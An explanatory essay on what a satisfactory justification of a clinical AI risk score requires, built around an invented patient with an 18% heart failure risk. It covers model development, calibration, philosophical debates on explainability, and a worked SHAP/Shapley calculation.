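# Explaining an AI risk score to a skeptical patient: what a satisfactory justification requires

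## What a patient asks when asking why

A clinical risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a stroke or a hospital stay, within a given time. Doctors have used such scores for decades, and some newer ones come from machine-learning models that run on patients' electronic records. Software that gives a clinician a score or advice about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. The patient eventually hears the score too, and may not believe it.

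In an invented example, a doctor tells a 58-year-old woman that a computer model puts her chance of a hospital admission for heart failure within five years at 18%. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. The reference value is 8%, the model's average score across a comparison group of patients. The model uses age, blood pressure, smoking status and whether the patient takes a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid from the body. The woman has high blood pressure, smokes and takes a diuretic. She feels perfectly well, thinks 18% is absurd, and asks why.

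### Where the 18% comes from

Her 18% comes from what happened to other people, not from a measurement of her body. The developers of a model like hers collect the records of patients whose later history they already know, some of whom went into hospital with heart failure within five years, though most did not. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the work in 13 steps, and the early ones are mostly decisions rather than calculations. The developers decide which people the model is for, which outcome it predicts, who will use it and for what decision. Then they choose the predictors, the patient characteristics used in the calculation, which can include only what a doctor would know on the day of the prediction. Ideally the data come from a study designed for the purpose, but Efthimiou and colleagues note that developers much more often reuse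 data that others collected for a different reason.

The simplest common design is a logistic regression. For the invented patient's four predictors it would look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × blood pressure + b₃ × smoker + b₄ × diuretic

Here p is the probability of an admission, and "smoker" and "diuretic" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. A computer finds the values of b that make the probabilities fit what happened to past patients as closely as possible. These values then stay fixed, and the software puts in a new patient's details and solves for p. A predictor can improve the result without being a cause of admission. Efthimiou and colleagues advise developers to prioritize likely causes, because these may carry over better to new settings, but not to drop a strong predictor merely because it isn't a cause. The diuretic may well be such a predictor, since doctors prescribe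 it to people who already have a problem.

Real models use more inputs, though not always many more. SCORE2-HF, a European heart failure score for people over 40 with no earlier cardiovascular disease, adds body mass index, kidney function and diabetes to age, smoking, blood pressure and blood-pressure drugs. Kaptoge, Keene and colleagues (2026) describe the score in *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease*. They built it from pooled data on 611,778 people, of whom 21,818 developed heart failure, and then adjusted it to four regions of Europe. After that adjustment, a 70-year-old woman who does not smoke and has no diabetes, hypertension or obesity gets an average ten-year risk of 6% in the low-risk region and 26% in the very high-risk one. If she asks "what about me gave this number?", a complete answer may have to include the risk level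 of her region, which is not about her.

Other developers let the computer choose more. Williams, Geba and colleagues (2019), in *A risk prediction model for heart failure hospitalization in type 2 diabetes*, picked out the strongest of 80 candidate predictors in the electronic records of 54,452 patients. Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records*, trained a neural network on routine hospital data to predict a first heart failure admission within three years. A network of this kind has no short sum that anyone could read through. In all of these models, someone has to choose the cutoff for "high risk" because the calculation doesn't produce one. Williams and colleagues set theirs at the top tenth of estimated risks.

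A score of 18% means that, if the model is right, about 18 of every 100 people with that score will be hospitalized with heart failure within five years, and about 82 will not. The score does not tell her which group she will be in. The 100 people may also be quite different from her, since a much older non-smoker with lower blood pressure could get the same score.

### Two ways of being right

A model can be right in its ranking and wrong in its percentages, so statisticians check the two separately.

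Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the C-statistic. Among all pairs of people in which one had the outcome and the other did not, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who had it. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Kaptoge and colleagues tested SCORE2-HF on three populations whose data they had not used to derive its weights, and the C-statistic was between 0.827 and 0.874, so the model ranked roughly 83 to 87 of every 100 pairs correctly. In the original data it was only 0.754. They attribute the difference to the wider range of ages in the outside populations, which makes sense because it is easy to rank a man of 80 above a man of 45. They also report good ranking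 within age subgroups, but a single C-statistic means little without knowing who was in the population.

A model can also rank patients well even though most of those near the top will not have the outcome. *Identification of patients at risk of new onset heart failure* describes a machine-learning model for the state of Maine with a C-statistic of 0.824. Of the patients it flagged, 10% developed heart failure within the year, about nine times the rate in the whole population (1.09%).

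Calibration, the "18 in 100" part, is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example of poor calibration in which a model predicts 7% for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk one, while the observed figures are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but anyone who made plans based on the 7% would be badly misled.

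Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk in Britain. On data from 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients by risk slightly better than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A better calibrated model would not have selected most of those extra 96 men.

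Calibration can go wrong because the disease is rarer where the doctor works than where the developers gathered their data, or because treatment has changed since. It also suffers from overfitting, where a model with too many adjustable parts for the amount of data picks up accidents of the past records. Van Calster and colleagues note that an overfitted model tends to overestimate the risk of high-risk patients, which is the error the invented patient suspects. The remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on people from outside the original data. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it important but often neglected. Kaptoge and colleagues externally validated SCORE2-HF with English records and found good calibration overall, with a slight overestimate for people under 70.

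### Six questions in one word

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) begins with a radiologist whose software gives a nodule in a patient's lung an 87% probability of being malignant, along with a heat map of the parts of the scan that most influenced the result. The patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, and the radiologist realises that she cannot say. Her difficulty is partly technical, but arguably it is also that "why" can be a request for quite different things, and in the case of the 58-year-old it could be a request for at least six.

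A patient may want to know why she should believe her risk score. Her doctor could reply, "They tried the model on patients from other hospitals, and of those who got 18%, about 18 in 100 were admitted to hospital with heart failure within five years." That is a good reason to believe the score, but it doesn't explain why hers is 18% when the average is 8%.

The patient may want to know what in her record produced the score. She might be told, "Your age, blood pressure, smoking and diuretic all pushed the score up." Software typically gets these stated factors from a method that divides the score among the inputs. The list is immediately useful if an entry is wrong, for example because she stopped taking the diuretic last spring. But a very poorly calibrated model can produce an equally tidy list. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and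 human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation may persuade people while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

The patient may instead be asking what is making her ill. The doctor first has to make clear that the model predicts a hospital admission and does not diagnose a disease. The doctor might then say, "Nobody has found heart failure in you. But years of high blood pressure strain the heart, and an ultrasound scan would show whether yours has been damaged." The doctor could have said this before anyone built the model, and it doesn't help the patient decide whether the right figure is 18%, 8% or 30%.

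A patient who asks why she got her score may want to know what would lower her risk. Advising her to stop smoking and reduce her blood pressure is sound with or without a score, but it doesn't explain where the score came from. Lowering the score is also different from lowering the risk. SCORE2-HF, for example, includes only whether a person smokes now, so a woman who quits could get the same score the next day as an otherwise similar woman who never smoked, even though her heart would not have recovered in that time.

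Suppose the doctor now recommends another daily tablet and she asks why she should take it. The doctor might answer, "Because you told me that you dread hospital more than you mind side effects, and this tablet makes a stay less likely." A patient with the same 18% risk and the opposite feelings about tablets could reasonably refuse. Even official thresholds contain a judgement of this kind. Under the 2021 European guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease, as Kaptoge and colleagues describe it, doctors should consider treating people without diabetes from a ten-year risk of 2.5% in their forties, 5% between 50 and 69, and 7.5% from the age of 70. A risk of 6% is therefore a reason to consider treatment at 45 but not at 75. Improving a score's calibration would not show whether these thresholds are right.

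Finally, the patient may want to know who is responsible for the score. Her doctor might say, "I am. I've looked at the score and I agree with it, and if it turns out to be wrong you come back to me." This matters a good deal to some patients, although a doctor can take full responsibility for a score that is wrong. One man interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it".

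*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations differently, into four kinds: factual (which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome), normative (why the standards are just), actionable (how to get the outcome corrected or reviewed) and institutional (who approved it and who supervises). It adds that providing one kind does not automatically satisfy the others, which is also the point of the six replies above. Its list does not separately include the cause of an illness, presumably because it is about institutional decisions. Disease is not usually the reason a bank refuses a loan, but a patient who asks "why" may be asking about their body or about their records.

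When a frightened woman of 58 asks "Why me?", she may also want consolation, which none of the replies addresses. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1978) remarked that many why-questions, perhaps most, are requests for justification or consolation rather than scientific explanation. His example of a request for consolation was Job asking why he had been singled out to suffer. Salmon set such questions aside, but he thought that mixing them up with requests for scientific explanation caused endless confusion.

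### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of why something is so. Here, both the model's score of 18% and the patient's risk need explaining, and the stated factors are an attempt to explain only the score. A justification consists of reasons that entitle a person to believe the score or act on it.

An explanation of a risk score can be correct without justifying the score. Suppose a clerk copied another woman's diuretic into the patient's file. "The diuretic raised your score" would correctly explain the score, but the score would still be unjustified. It also seems possible to justify trusting a result without explaining it. People have good grounds to believe a kitchen thermometer without knowing what is inside it, provided somebody has checked it against boiling water.

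*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports definitions in which, roughly, an explanation describes how the system arrived at a prediction and a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. This distinction is clear but covers only belief, and a patient who has been prescribed a drug also wants reasons to take it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which is about reason-giving in law, uses a broader notion of justification. It defines an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as also giving reasons why the decision is right and just.

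The sources disagree on how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* treats explanation as part of justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a looser definition from Biran and Cotton, in which a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. The stricter definition suits a court, where the judge's reasons are supposed to have produced the ruling, so a judge who hides them has hardly justified it. A prediction is different because its track record exists whether or not anyone can follow the calculation. If the stricter definition still applies in medicine, a clinic that cannot say what moved a patient's score has not yet justified it to her, however well calibrated it is. Under the looser definition, the clinic may at least have justified believing the score.

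## Philosophical arguments about what patients are owed

Suppose researchers have tested the woman's model thoroughly, and about 18 in 100 people with her score go into hospital with heart failure. Philosophers disagree about whether her clinic owes her anything more. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations from medical AI. It keeps a running count of each side over six years of publications and finds no consensus and no trend.

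One camp follows the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add "explicability" to the four principles common in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) defends Floridi's view against critics who think the four principles already cover whatever explicability requires. If those critics are right, the clinic would owe a patient an explanation only where it helped them choose, kept them from harm or made their treatment fairer, and someone would have to show that it did.

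### Proven accuracy is enough

London's argument of 2019, parts of which Blackman and Veerapen quote, goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and their theories about it are less dependable than good tests.
2. Careful testing can show that something works even when nobody knows why.
3. Choosing a less accurate tool over a more accurate one leads to avoidable illness and death.
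4. So doctors may use a model that has proved accurate, and nobody should make explanation a general condition of using it.

History supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Those surgeons would have given a clear and convincing explanation to any patient who asked for one. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) compares a medical AI system to a hammer, on the grounds that nobody asks how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job.

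Blackman and Veerapen quote some critics who answer that a proven drug is more likely than a proven model to work in a new setting. The critics cite a model that beat expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen treat this as a complaint about testing, because a doctor can find out who was in the training data and compare them with her patient whether or not the software explains its outputs.

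They seem to be right about that, though an explanation may reveal a fault sooner. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-ray images. It did very well there but badly elsewhere, because its predictions depended on which X-ray machine had taken the picture, and Mount Sinai used one machine only for high-risk patients in intensive care. Use at other sites exposed the problem, but Amann and colleagues point out that explanation methods let developers find such errors before clinical testing begins.

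An accurate prediction also doesn't necessarily lead to better health. Critics of London note that people respond differently to an algorithm than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. If the woman decides that 18% is absurd and goes home, the model's accuracy hasn't helped her. In his third premise, London compares tools by their accuracy, but he arguably should compare them by what happens to patients afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also disputes the sacrifice in accuracy, denying that models people can follow have to be less accurate.

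Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They argue that a doctor has good grounds to believe a result if a reliable process produced it, and that people can establish reliability without looking inside the process, as with the kitchen thermometer. On their view, this holds even for a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow.

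Durán and Jongsma think transparency helps less than people expect, because it moves the problem of trust from the algorithm to whatever explains it. Suppose one algorithm classifies moles and a second program reports that the first relied on size, shape and colour. That report may omit something important, and anyone who wants to check the second program will need a third.

This is a good argument against taking a feature attribution on faith, but it doesn't seem to apply to the simplest models. The woman's doctor could work through a four-predictor formula on a pocket calculator, without a second program to explain it. One could also argue that reliability faces the same regress, because a doctor who relies on a track record has to trust the people who compiled it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, say that their commentators' most prominent worries were about reliability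 as an alternative to transparency. The best answer is probably that researchers can check a prediction against what later happened to the patient, while they usually have nothing as firm to check a heat map against.

Durán and Jongsma hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they begin with this gap between justified belief and justified action. Belief and action are hard to separate in a clinic, because "You are at high risk" sounds like a statement of fact, but a doctor who says it has often half decided to treat.

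### Reasons in terms of the patient's values

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, take a model's reliability for granted and argue that the patient is still missing something:

1. A medical decision should fit the patient's values, and she should be able to see why it does.
2. A recommendation from a black box doesn't let her see this, however reliable it is.
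3. Revealing how the algorithm reached the recommendation rarely helps, because its route may have nothing to do with what she cares about.
4. So she is entitled to a different kind of information: reasons that connect the recommendation to her values.

The main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm built to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, counted for less when the patient's health is poor) recommends palliative care. Her physician, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy. He can't explain the recommendation, but he follows it because studies show that the algorithm does better on average than doctors. Alice can't tell whether the recommendation accounts for the birth at all.

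Good evidence that a decision suits the patient would not be enough either. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a physician who says, in effect, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years, and this is the best option for you." He is right, and the patient has excellent grounds to believe him, but he has still made himself the person who decides about her body. This argument seems convincing for treatment decisions. If it is, even a perfect track record is not a sufficient justification for following a model, because telling a patient to trust the model since it's nearly always right also takes the decision away from her.

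Their third premise rests on the case of Hal, who also has cancer. An explanation tool shows that the algorithm recommended palliative care partly because Hal plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Hal may well reject the advice as silly. But suppose he loves food, and chemotherapy would give him a few more months of life but also nausea and mouth sores. Palliative care would then suit him, and a true explanation of the algorithm could lead him to reject it.

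"Justifiable AI" is a proposed, hypothetical system in which one program makes a recommendation and a second, based on a language model, writes one or more arguments for it. These arguments needn't describe how the first program worked. For a patient named Alice, the second program might write that chemotherapy would give her only six more months and make her less comfortable. The physician checks that this is medically sound, Alice replies that she wants those six months, and they choose chemotherapy. The system doesn't need a complete list of her values in advance, so it avoids the long questionnaire that such a list would require.

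Patients may feel alienated from advice that a machine reached for bad reasons, even if good reasons exist. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that some people oppose slavery for bad reasons, and this doesn't weaken anyone else's opposition. The reply works only if researchers have already shown that the algorithm is reliable, as Muralidharan and colleagues assume. Anyone can assess the case against slavery without relying on people who oppose it for bad reasons, but Hal can't assess a prognosis without relying on the algorithm, and the badminton is some evidence that it will go wrong for other patients.

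A program that can write a plausible case for any recommendation can write one for a bad recommendation, so the physician must check each argument against the facts and medical knowledge. If she can do that unaided, it is less clear what the first program contributed. In Alice's case, she and Bob end up ignoring it, though its benefit may have been to give them something definite to disagree with.

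Regulators may find the idea useful even if nobody builds the system. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws on Singapore's experience, proposes letting authorities judge a tool by its justifiability when the tool isn't explainable.

### Where values enter a risk score

The 58-year-old, though, has a number and no recommendation. Her feelings about hospitals and tablets don't affect whether 18 in 100 people like her will be admitted. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the objection that AI might be confined to the medical facts. They reply that doctors don't use it this way, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorts chemotherapy regimens into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. They add that even a purely factual output has to meet some standards, and that somebody should probably understand why it meets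 them, but they don't specify the standards. For a bare score, the obvious candidate is reliability, which Durán and Jongsma defend. The argument from values therefore adds little to the case for explaining the 18%, except that somebody chose to predict hospital admissions rather than, say, breathlessness on the stairs.

It has much more force against the words "high risk". Suppose that a tablet prevents a quarter of admissions among people like her. Let p be her risk without the tablet, A how bad an admission would be for her, and T how bad it would be to take the tablet every day for five years. The tablet is worth taking, by her own lights, if

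p × ¼ × A > T

or, rearranged, if p is greater than 4 × T / A. If she thinks an admission would be 40 times as bad as five years of tablets, her threshold is 4/40, or 10%, and at 18% she should take them. If she thinks it only 20 times as bad, her threshold is 20% and she should decline. The model supplies p and clinical trials supply the quarter, but only she can supply the ratio of A to T. (Real decisions are messier, since tablets have several effects and few people can put a number on their dread of hospital.)

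A clinic that calls everyone above 10% "high risk" has either chosen this ratio for her or set the cutoff for other reasons. If it labels the top tenth of scores, for instance, the cutoff may reflect how many patients its nurses can look after. With twice as many nurses, it might label the top fifth, and a patient could become "high risk" with no change in her health. So when the woman asks why the doctor calls her high-risk, a list of stated factors is an incomplete answer. The doctor should also explain where the cutoff is, who set it, and what they were weighing.

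### Explanation depends on the purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, doubt that anyone can say whether a model is explainable without first saying to whom and for what purpose. They treat explaining as communication that aims at understanding, and understanding something as being able to draw the right inferences about it. Someone who can keep food fresh in a fridge understands it well enough for everyday use, but not well enough to repair it. The inferences that matter therefore depend on the purpose. They conclude that a model is explainable to an audience only to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw those inferences.

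Nyrup and Robinson test this on a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. The model is a simple sum of nine inputs from brain scans and clinical records, and its predictions were 88% accurate on patients from outside the original data. Its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree when it is used for further research, since neuroscientists can relate each input to earlier studies. But they think it is not fully explainable to a doctor deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity that the model uses, and nobody knows whether such differences would make its predictions less accurate.

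A doctor who already uses the model must also work out how to combine its prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is also associated with recovery. If the same brain activity that raises the score also produces the enzyme, a positive test adds little new evidence. The woman's "but I feel perfectly well" raises the same difficulty. Her doctor can read every weight in the formula and still not know how far feeling well should lower the 18%. If most people in the data with her blood pressure and her diuretic also felt well, her feeling well should hardly lower the estimate.

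One objection to this account is that anything could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson consider a patient in a coma whose relatives believe in astrology. They accept that if the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, the positions of the stars would explain it well. But they reply that in nearly every medical conversation people also want the story to be true. They add that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative, and they think this ethical objection is stronger than saying that astrology never explains anything.

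This seems right, but it means we can't use the theory to work out what the woman's clinic owes her until someone has decided which purposes count. Nyrup and Robinson say they are those of the people discussing whether the model is explainable, who may not include the patient. Their reason is that this leaves room to argue about what patients ought to be able to do, whatever they happen to want. Still, a hospital committee could declare a model explainable because doctors can use it safely, which would not help the woman decide about her tablets.

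### Contesting or refusing the score

A patient might want an explanation so that she can contest the result. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm hold that patients must be able to contest an AI system's conclusions about them. Their reasoning is presumably that a patient is entitled to challenge a conclusion that affects her care, and she can't do so effectively without knowing what it rests on, so the clinic must tell her.

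The patient can contest the 18% without any explanation, by asking for a second opinion or an ultrasound scan, and often that would be the better course. But a second doctor who ran the same model on the same file would miss an error like the copied diuretic, and only someone who knows that the model uses diuretics would think of checking. That is a strong argument for showing her the inputs, but a weaker one for telling her how much each contributed, although this would help her see which errors are worth pursuing.

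The case for contestability is stronger when a score takes something away from a patient. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources, where one patient's gain may be another's loss. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) examines decisions to stop treatment that doctors consider futile. Families often dispute these decisions because nobody has been open with them about what to expect, or about whether the real reason is futility or rationing. A black box may make that worse, though the paper accepts that greater accuracy might compensate. Nobody is refusing the 58-year-old anything, so she has less to contest than she would if a low score kept her off a heart clinic's waiting list.

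Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse, as Hatherley (2024) reports in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* In its strong version, a patient may refuse any diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI, because people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future of society, such as the concern that AI will come to control important institutions. Hatherley objects that people have had rational concerns about managed care for years, and it doesn't follow that each patient may opt out of it. As machine learning becomes part of ordinary X-ray and ECG machines, a hospital would also have to run two parallel systems to honor the right. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand a reduction in the use of AI, but Hatherley thinks this concession severely weakens the rationale for the right. Hatherley's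 position seems stronger. The woman can ignore the 18% without burdening the clinic, but it's hard to see why she could insist on equipment with no machine learning in it.

### No duty to disclose, until she asks

Hatherley concludes that clinicians do nothing wrong merely by failing to tell patients that they used machine learning. He limits this conclusion to systems that advise a clinician and do not change after approval. He also answers three arguments besides the one based on a right to refuse.

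Some ethicists think that doctors should disclose their use of AI systems because attackers could manipulate the inputs, performance may drop in a new hospital, and the system may work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the first danger is exaggerated, since the more likely motive for such attacks is insurance fraud. For the other two, he thinks hospitals should reject an unreliable system or give it a very small role instead of warning patients, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who could reduce it.

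Other writers say that the use of AI is "material", meaning relevant enough to a patient's decision that her consent isn't properly informed unless she knows about it. They expect many patients to change their minds on learning of it. Hatherley answers that patients in a homophobic society might also change their minds on learning that their doctor is gay, and that doctors clearly have no duty to disclose that. He also borrows the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's comparison with a doctor's own judgement, which draws on vague memories of lectures, recent journals and her last 30 patients, none of which she lists for the patient.

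The last argument appeals to the patient's autonomy. Some systems have values built into them. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, is designed to keep blood sugar well controlled, although some patients would put more weight on avoiding dangerously low levels. And if a system is opaque, a doctor asked "why this diagnosis and not that one?" may only be able to say that the AI said so. Hatherley replies that textbooks also have values built into them, and that doctors can still discuss the options with their patients. Disclosing the use of an opaque system wouldn't answer the patient's question either, and a doctor who has no other answer has let the system play too large a part in the decision.

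These arguments concern what doctors must tell patients without being asked. The woman already knows about the model and is asking about it, so not all of Hatherley's replies apply to her. The one about refusal does, because asking a question doesn't create a right to care without AI. Cohen's comparison is much weaker here. A doctor needn't volunteer that an idea came from a half-remembered lecture, but she shouldn't hide it if a patient asks. Likewise, evading a patient's question about an AI tool would be wrong even where not mentioning the tool may be acceptable.

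On risk, Hatherley says that hospitals should deal with unreliable models before using them, and a patient can reasonably ask whether her hospital did. His point about "the AI said so" also helps the patient, because it assumes that the model informs a judgement the doctor makes for herself. That fits a doctor who looks at a score and decides to order a scan, but not one who passes on the figure of 18%, which she has no independent way of reaching. The doctor can give her own reasons for thinking that the patient's heart needs attention, but to justify the number she has to talk about the model.

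### Leaving medical explanation to people

In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that physicians mainly need to judge how far to rely on each piece of advice, and that explanations produced after the fact are poor guides to this. They propose that explainable AI (XAI) software instead provide calibrated confidence scores, alerts when a patient is unlike the people in the training data, and relevant reference cases. A physician might use this information when explaining a risk score to a patient.

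Nyrup and Robinson recount an example that gives this some support. Clinicians who worked with a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, weren't interested in an interpretation of the cause, since they would treat the patient the same way regardless. They did want to know which data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions they had designed it for.

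*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the opposite side. It grants that such explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that they can still improve users' understanding, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the first two claims. The third depends on what counts as a justification. If a clinician cites a factor from the explanation that is also a good medical reason, such as high blood pressure, that reason justifies her decision, and the tool has only reminded her of it.

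Cabitza and Parimbelli write about physicians, so their proposal needs some care with a patient. It would be very useful to be able to tell the 58-year-old, "The software gives no warning that you're unlike the people it was tested on." Reference cases, however, could mislead her. If her doctor shows her five randomly chosen patients with a true risk of 18%, there is about a 37% chance (0.82⁵) that none of them went into hospital, and she might easily conclude that her own risk is close to zero. Her doctor would also still have to explain what may be wrong with her heart.

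### Do we ask more of models than of doctors?

Defenders of black boxes can also argue that it is a double standard to demand more from software than patients accept from doctors. Clinicians constantly judge how a patient's age or other illnesses should change her treatment, often with no trial to guide them. They may not know what led them to a judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree. London adds, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods.

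Hatherley thinks it is inconsistent to have doctors disclose the biases of algorithms but not their own. His critics reply that biased software is more dangerous, because it is opaque and because users grow less watchful of automated systems over time. Hatherley responds that people, especially experts, often reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement. He concludes that doctors are plausibly more likely to act on their own biases than on a machine's. Both tendencies are real, but he does not show which is stronger in a busy clinic. He also notes that lawsuits and lost reputation give developers a motive to avoid bias. This is true, although lawsuits tend to come after patients have been harmed.

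Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish between justifying a decision and revealing how someone reached it, which resolves much of the dispute about opacity. A patient who asks her doctor "why?" wants reasons she can assess, not a report on the doctor's brain. Those reasons can be good even if the doctor really acted on a hunch. Asking for such reasons from a doctor who uses a model isn't a double standard. Demanding a faithful account of the model's inner workings might be, if nobody would demand such an account of the doctor's own thinking.

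Amann and colleagues instead compare AI tools with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how a blood test works but can't explain an individual result, whereas AI tools can often show which features mattered for one patient. By that comparison, requiring an AI tool to state its factors asks more of it than doctors expect of their other instruments. But if the woman doubts a cholesterol reading, the laboratory can take more blood and measure it again, while running the model again on the same entries will give the same 18%. Because she has fewer ways to check the score, it seems fair that she should hear more about how it was produced.

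A model's developers can say how often its 18% predictions came true, but few doctors could say how often their own worries about patients did. A patient who wanted to apply one standard to both might reasonably ask her doctor for a track record.

### What argument cannot settle

Several of these disputes depend on empirical facts. Muralidharan and colleagues say it isn't clear whether patients would reject good advice after learning that a machine reached it for an odd reason. The argument for contestability relies on the assumption that patients who see the inputs will notice mistakes in them. London's opponents assume that people use a model better when they understand it, but a tidy explanation might lead them to believe the model when it is wrong.

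Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts. Suppose a clinic can choose between a black-box model and one simple enough for a patient to work through with a pencil. For every 1,000 patients, the simple model misses two more who will be admitted to hospital. Trials could establish that figure, but not whether it is acceptable to miss those two people, who would presumably object, so that all 1,000 can see where their scores came from.

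## How a model's stated factors are calculated and what they mean

Suppose the clinic decides to explain the 58-year-old's 18% risk score to her. Her doctor's software lists four stated factors with a number beside each, and the diuretic has the largest number. Software often calculates these numbers with SHAP, a feature attribution method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score in a comparison group, here 18% and 8%, and divides it among the model's inputs.

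### Dividing up the 18%

The division is easiest to follow in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its terms. On this scale 8% is −2.44 and 18% is −1.51, so SHAP divides a difference of 0.93 among the inputs. For a model that is a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee calculate each input's share by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. This rule treats the inputs as independent of one another.

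| Input | Coefficient | Her value | Group average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.06 per year | 58 | 57 | +0.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.0125 per mmHg | 150 | 130 | +0.25 |
| Smoker | 0.16 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.12 |
| Diuretic | 0.625 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| Total | | | | +0.93 |

The diuretic's +0.50 comes from 0.625 × (1 − 0.20), because 20% of the comparison group take the drug. SHAP compares her with an average over that whole group, not with somebody who takes no diuretic. If the diuretic had been recorded by mistake, correcting the record would lower her log-odds by the full 0.625 and her score to about 11%. A patient who takes no diuretic gets a contribution of −0.125, so the software could list not taking the drug as a factor that lowered his score.

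It would be a mistake to read +0.50 as 50 percentage points, or as a 50% increase in risk. It multiplies her odds by about 1.65. (The 8% is also an average of log-odds, converted back to a percentage. Averaging the patients' percentages directly would usually give a slightly higher figure.)

### The Shapley value

Patients think in percentages, and a score is harder to divide among its factors on that scale. If we change only the diuretic for an average patient, the score rises from 8.0% to 12.6%, or about 4.5 points. If we change age, blood pressure and smoking first, the score reaches 11.8%, and adding the diuretic then raises it to 18.1%, or 6.3 points. Both are correct calculations of what the diuretic added.

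The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same difficulty in 1953, for players who win something together and have to split it when each player's usefulness depends on who else is already playing. His solution was to go through every order in which the players could join, note what each one adds on joining, and take the average. Four inputs can join in 24 orders, and averaged over all of them the diuretic adds 5.4 points. In symbols, the Shapley value of input i is

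φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is how much also learning i changes that expected output. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four inputs, it is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other inputs, and 1/12 otherwise.

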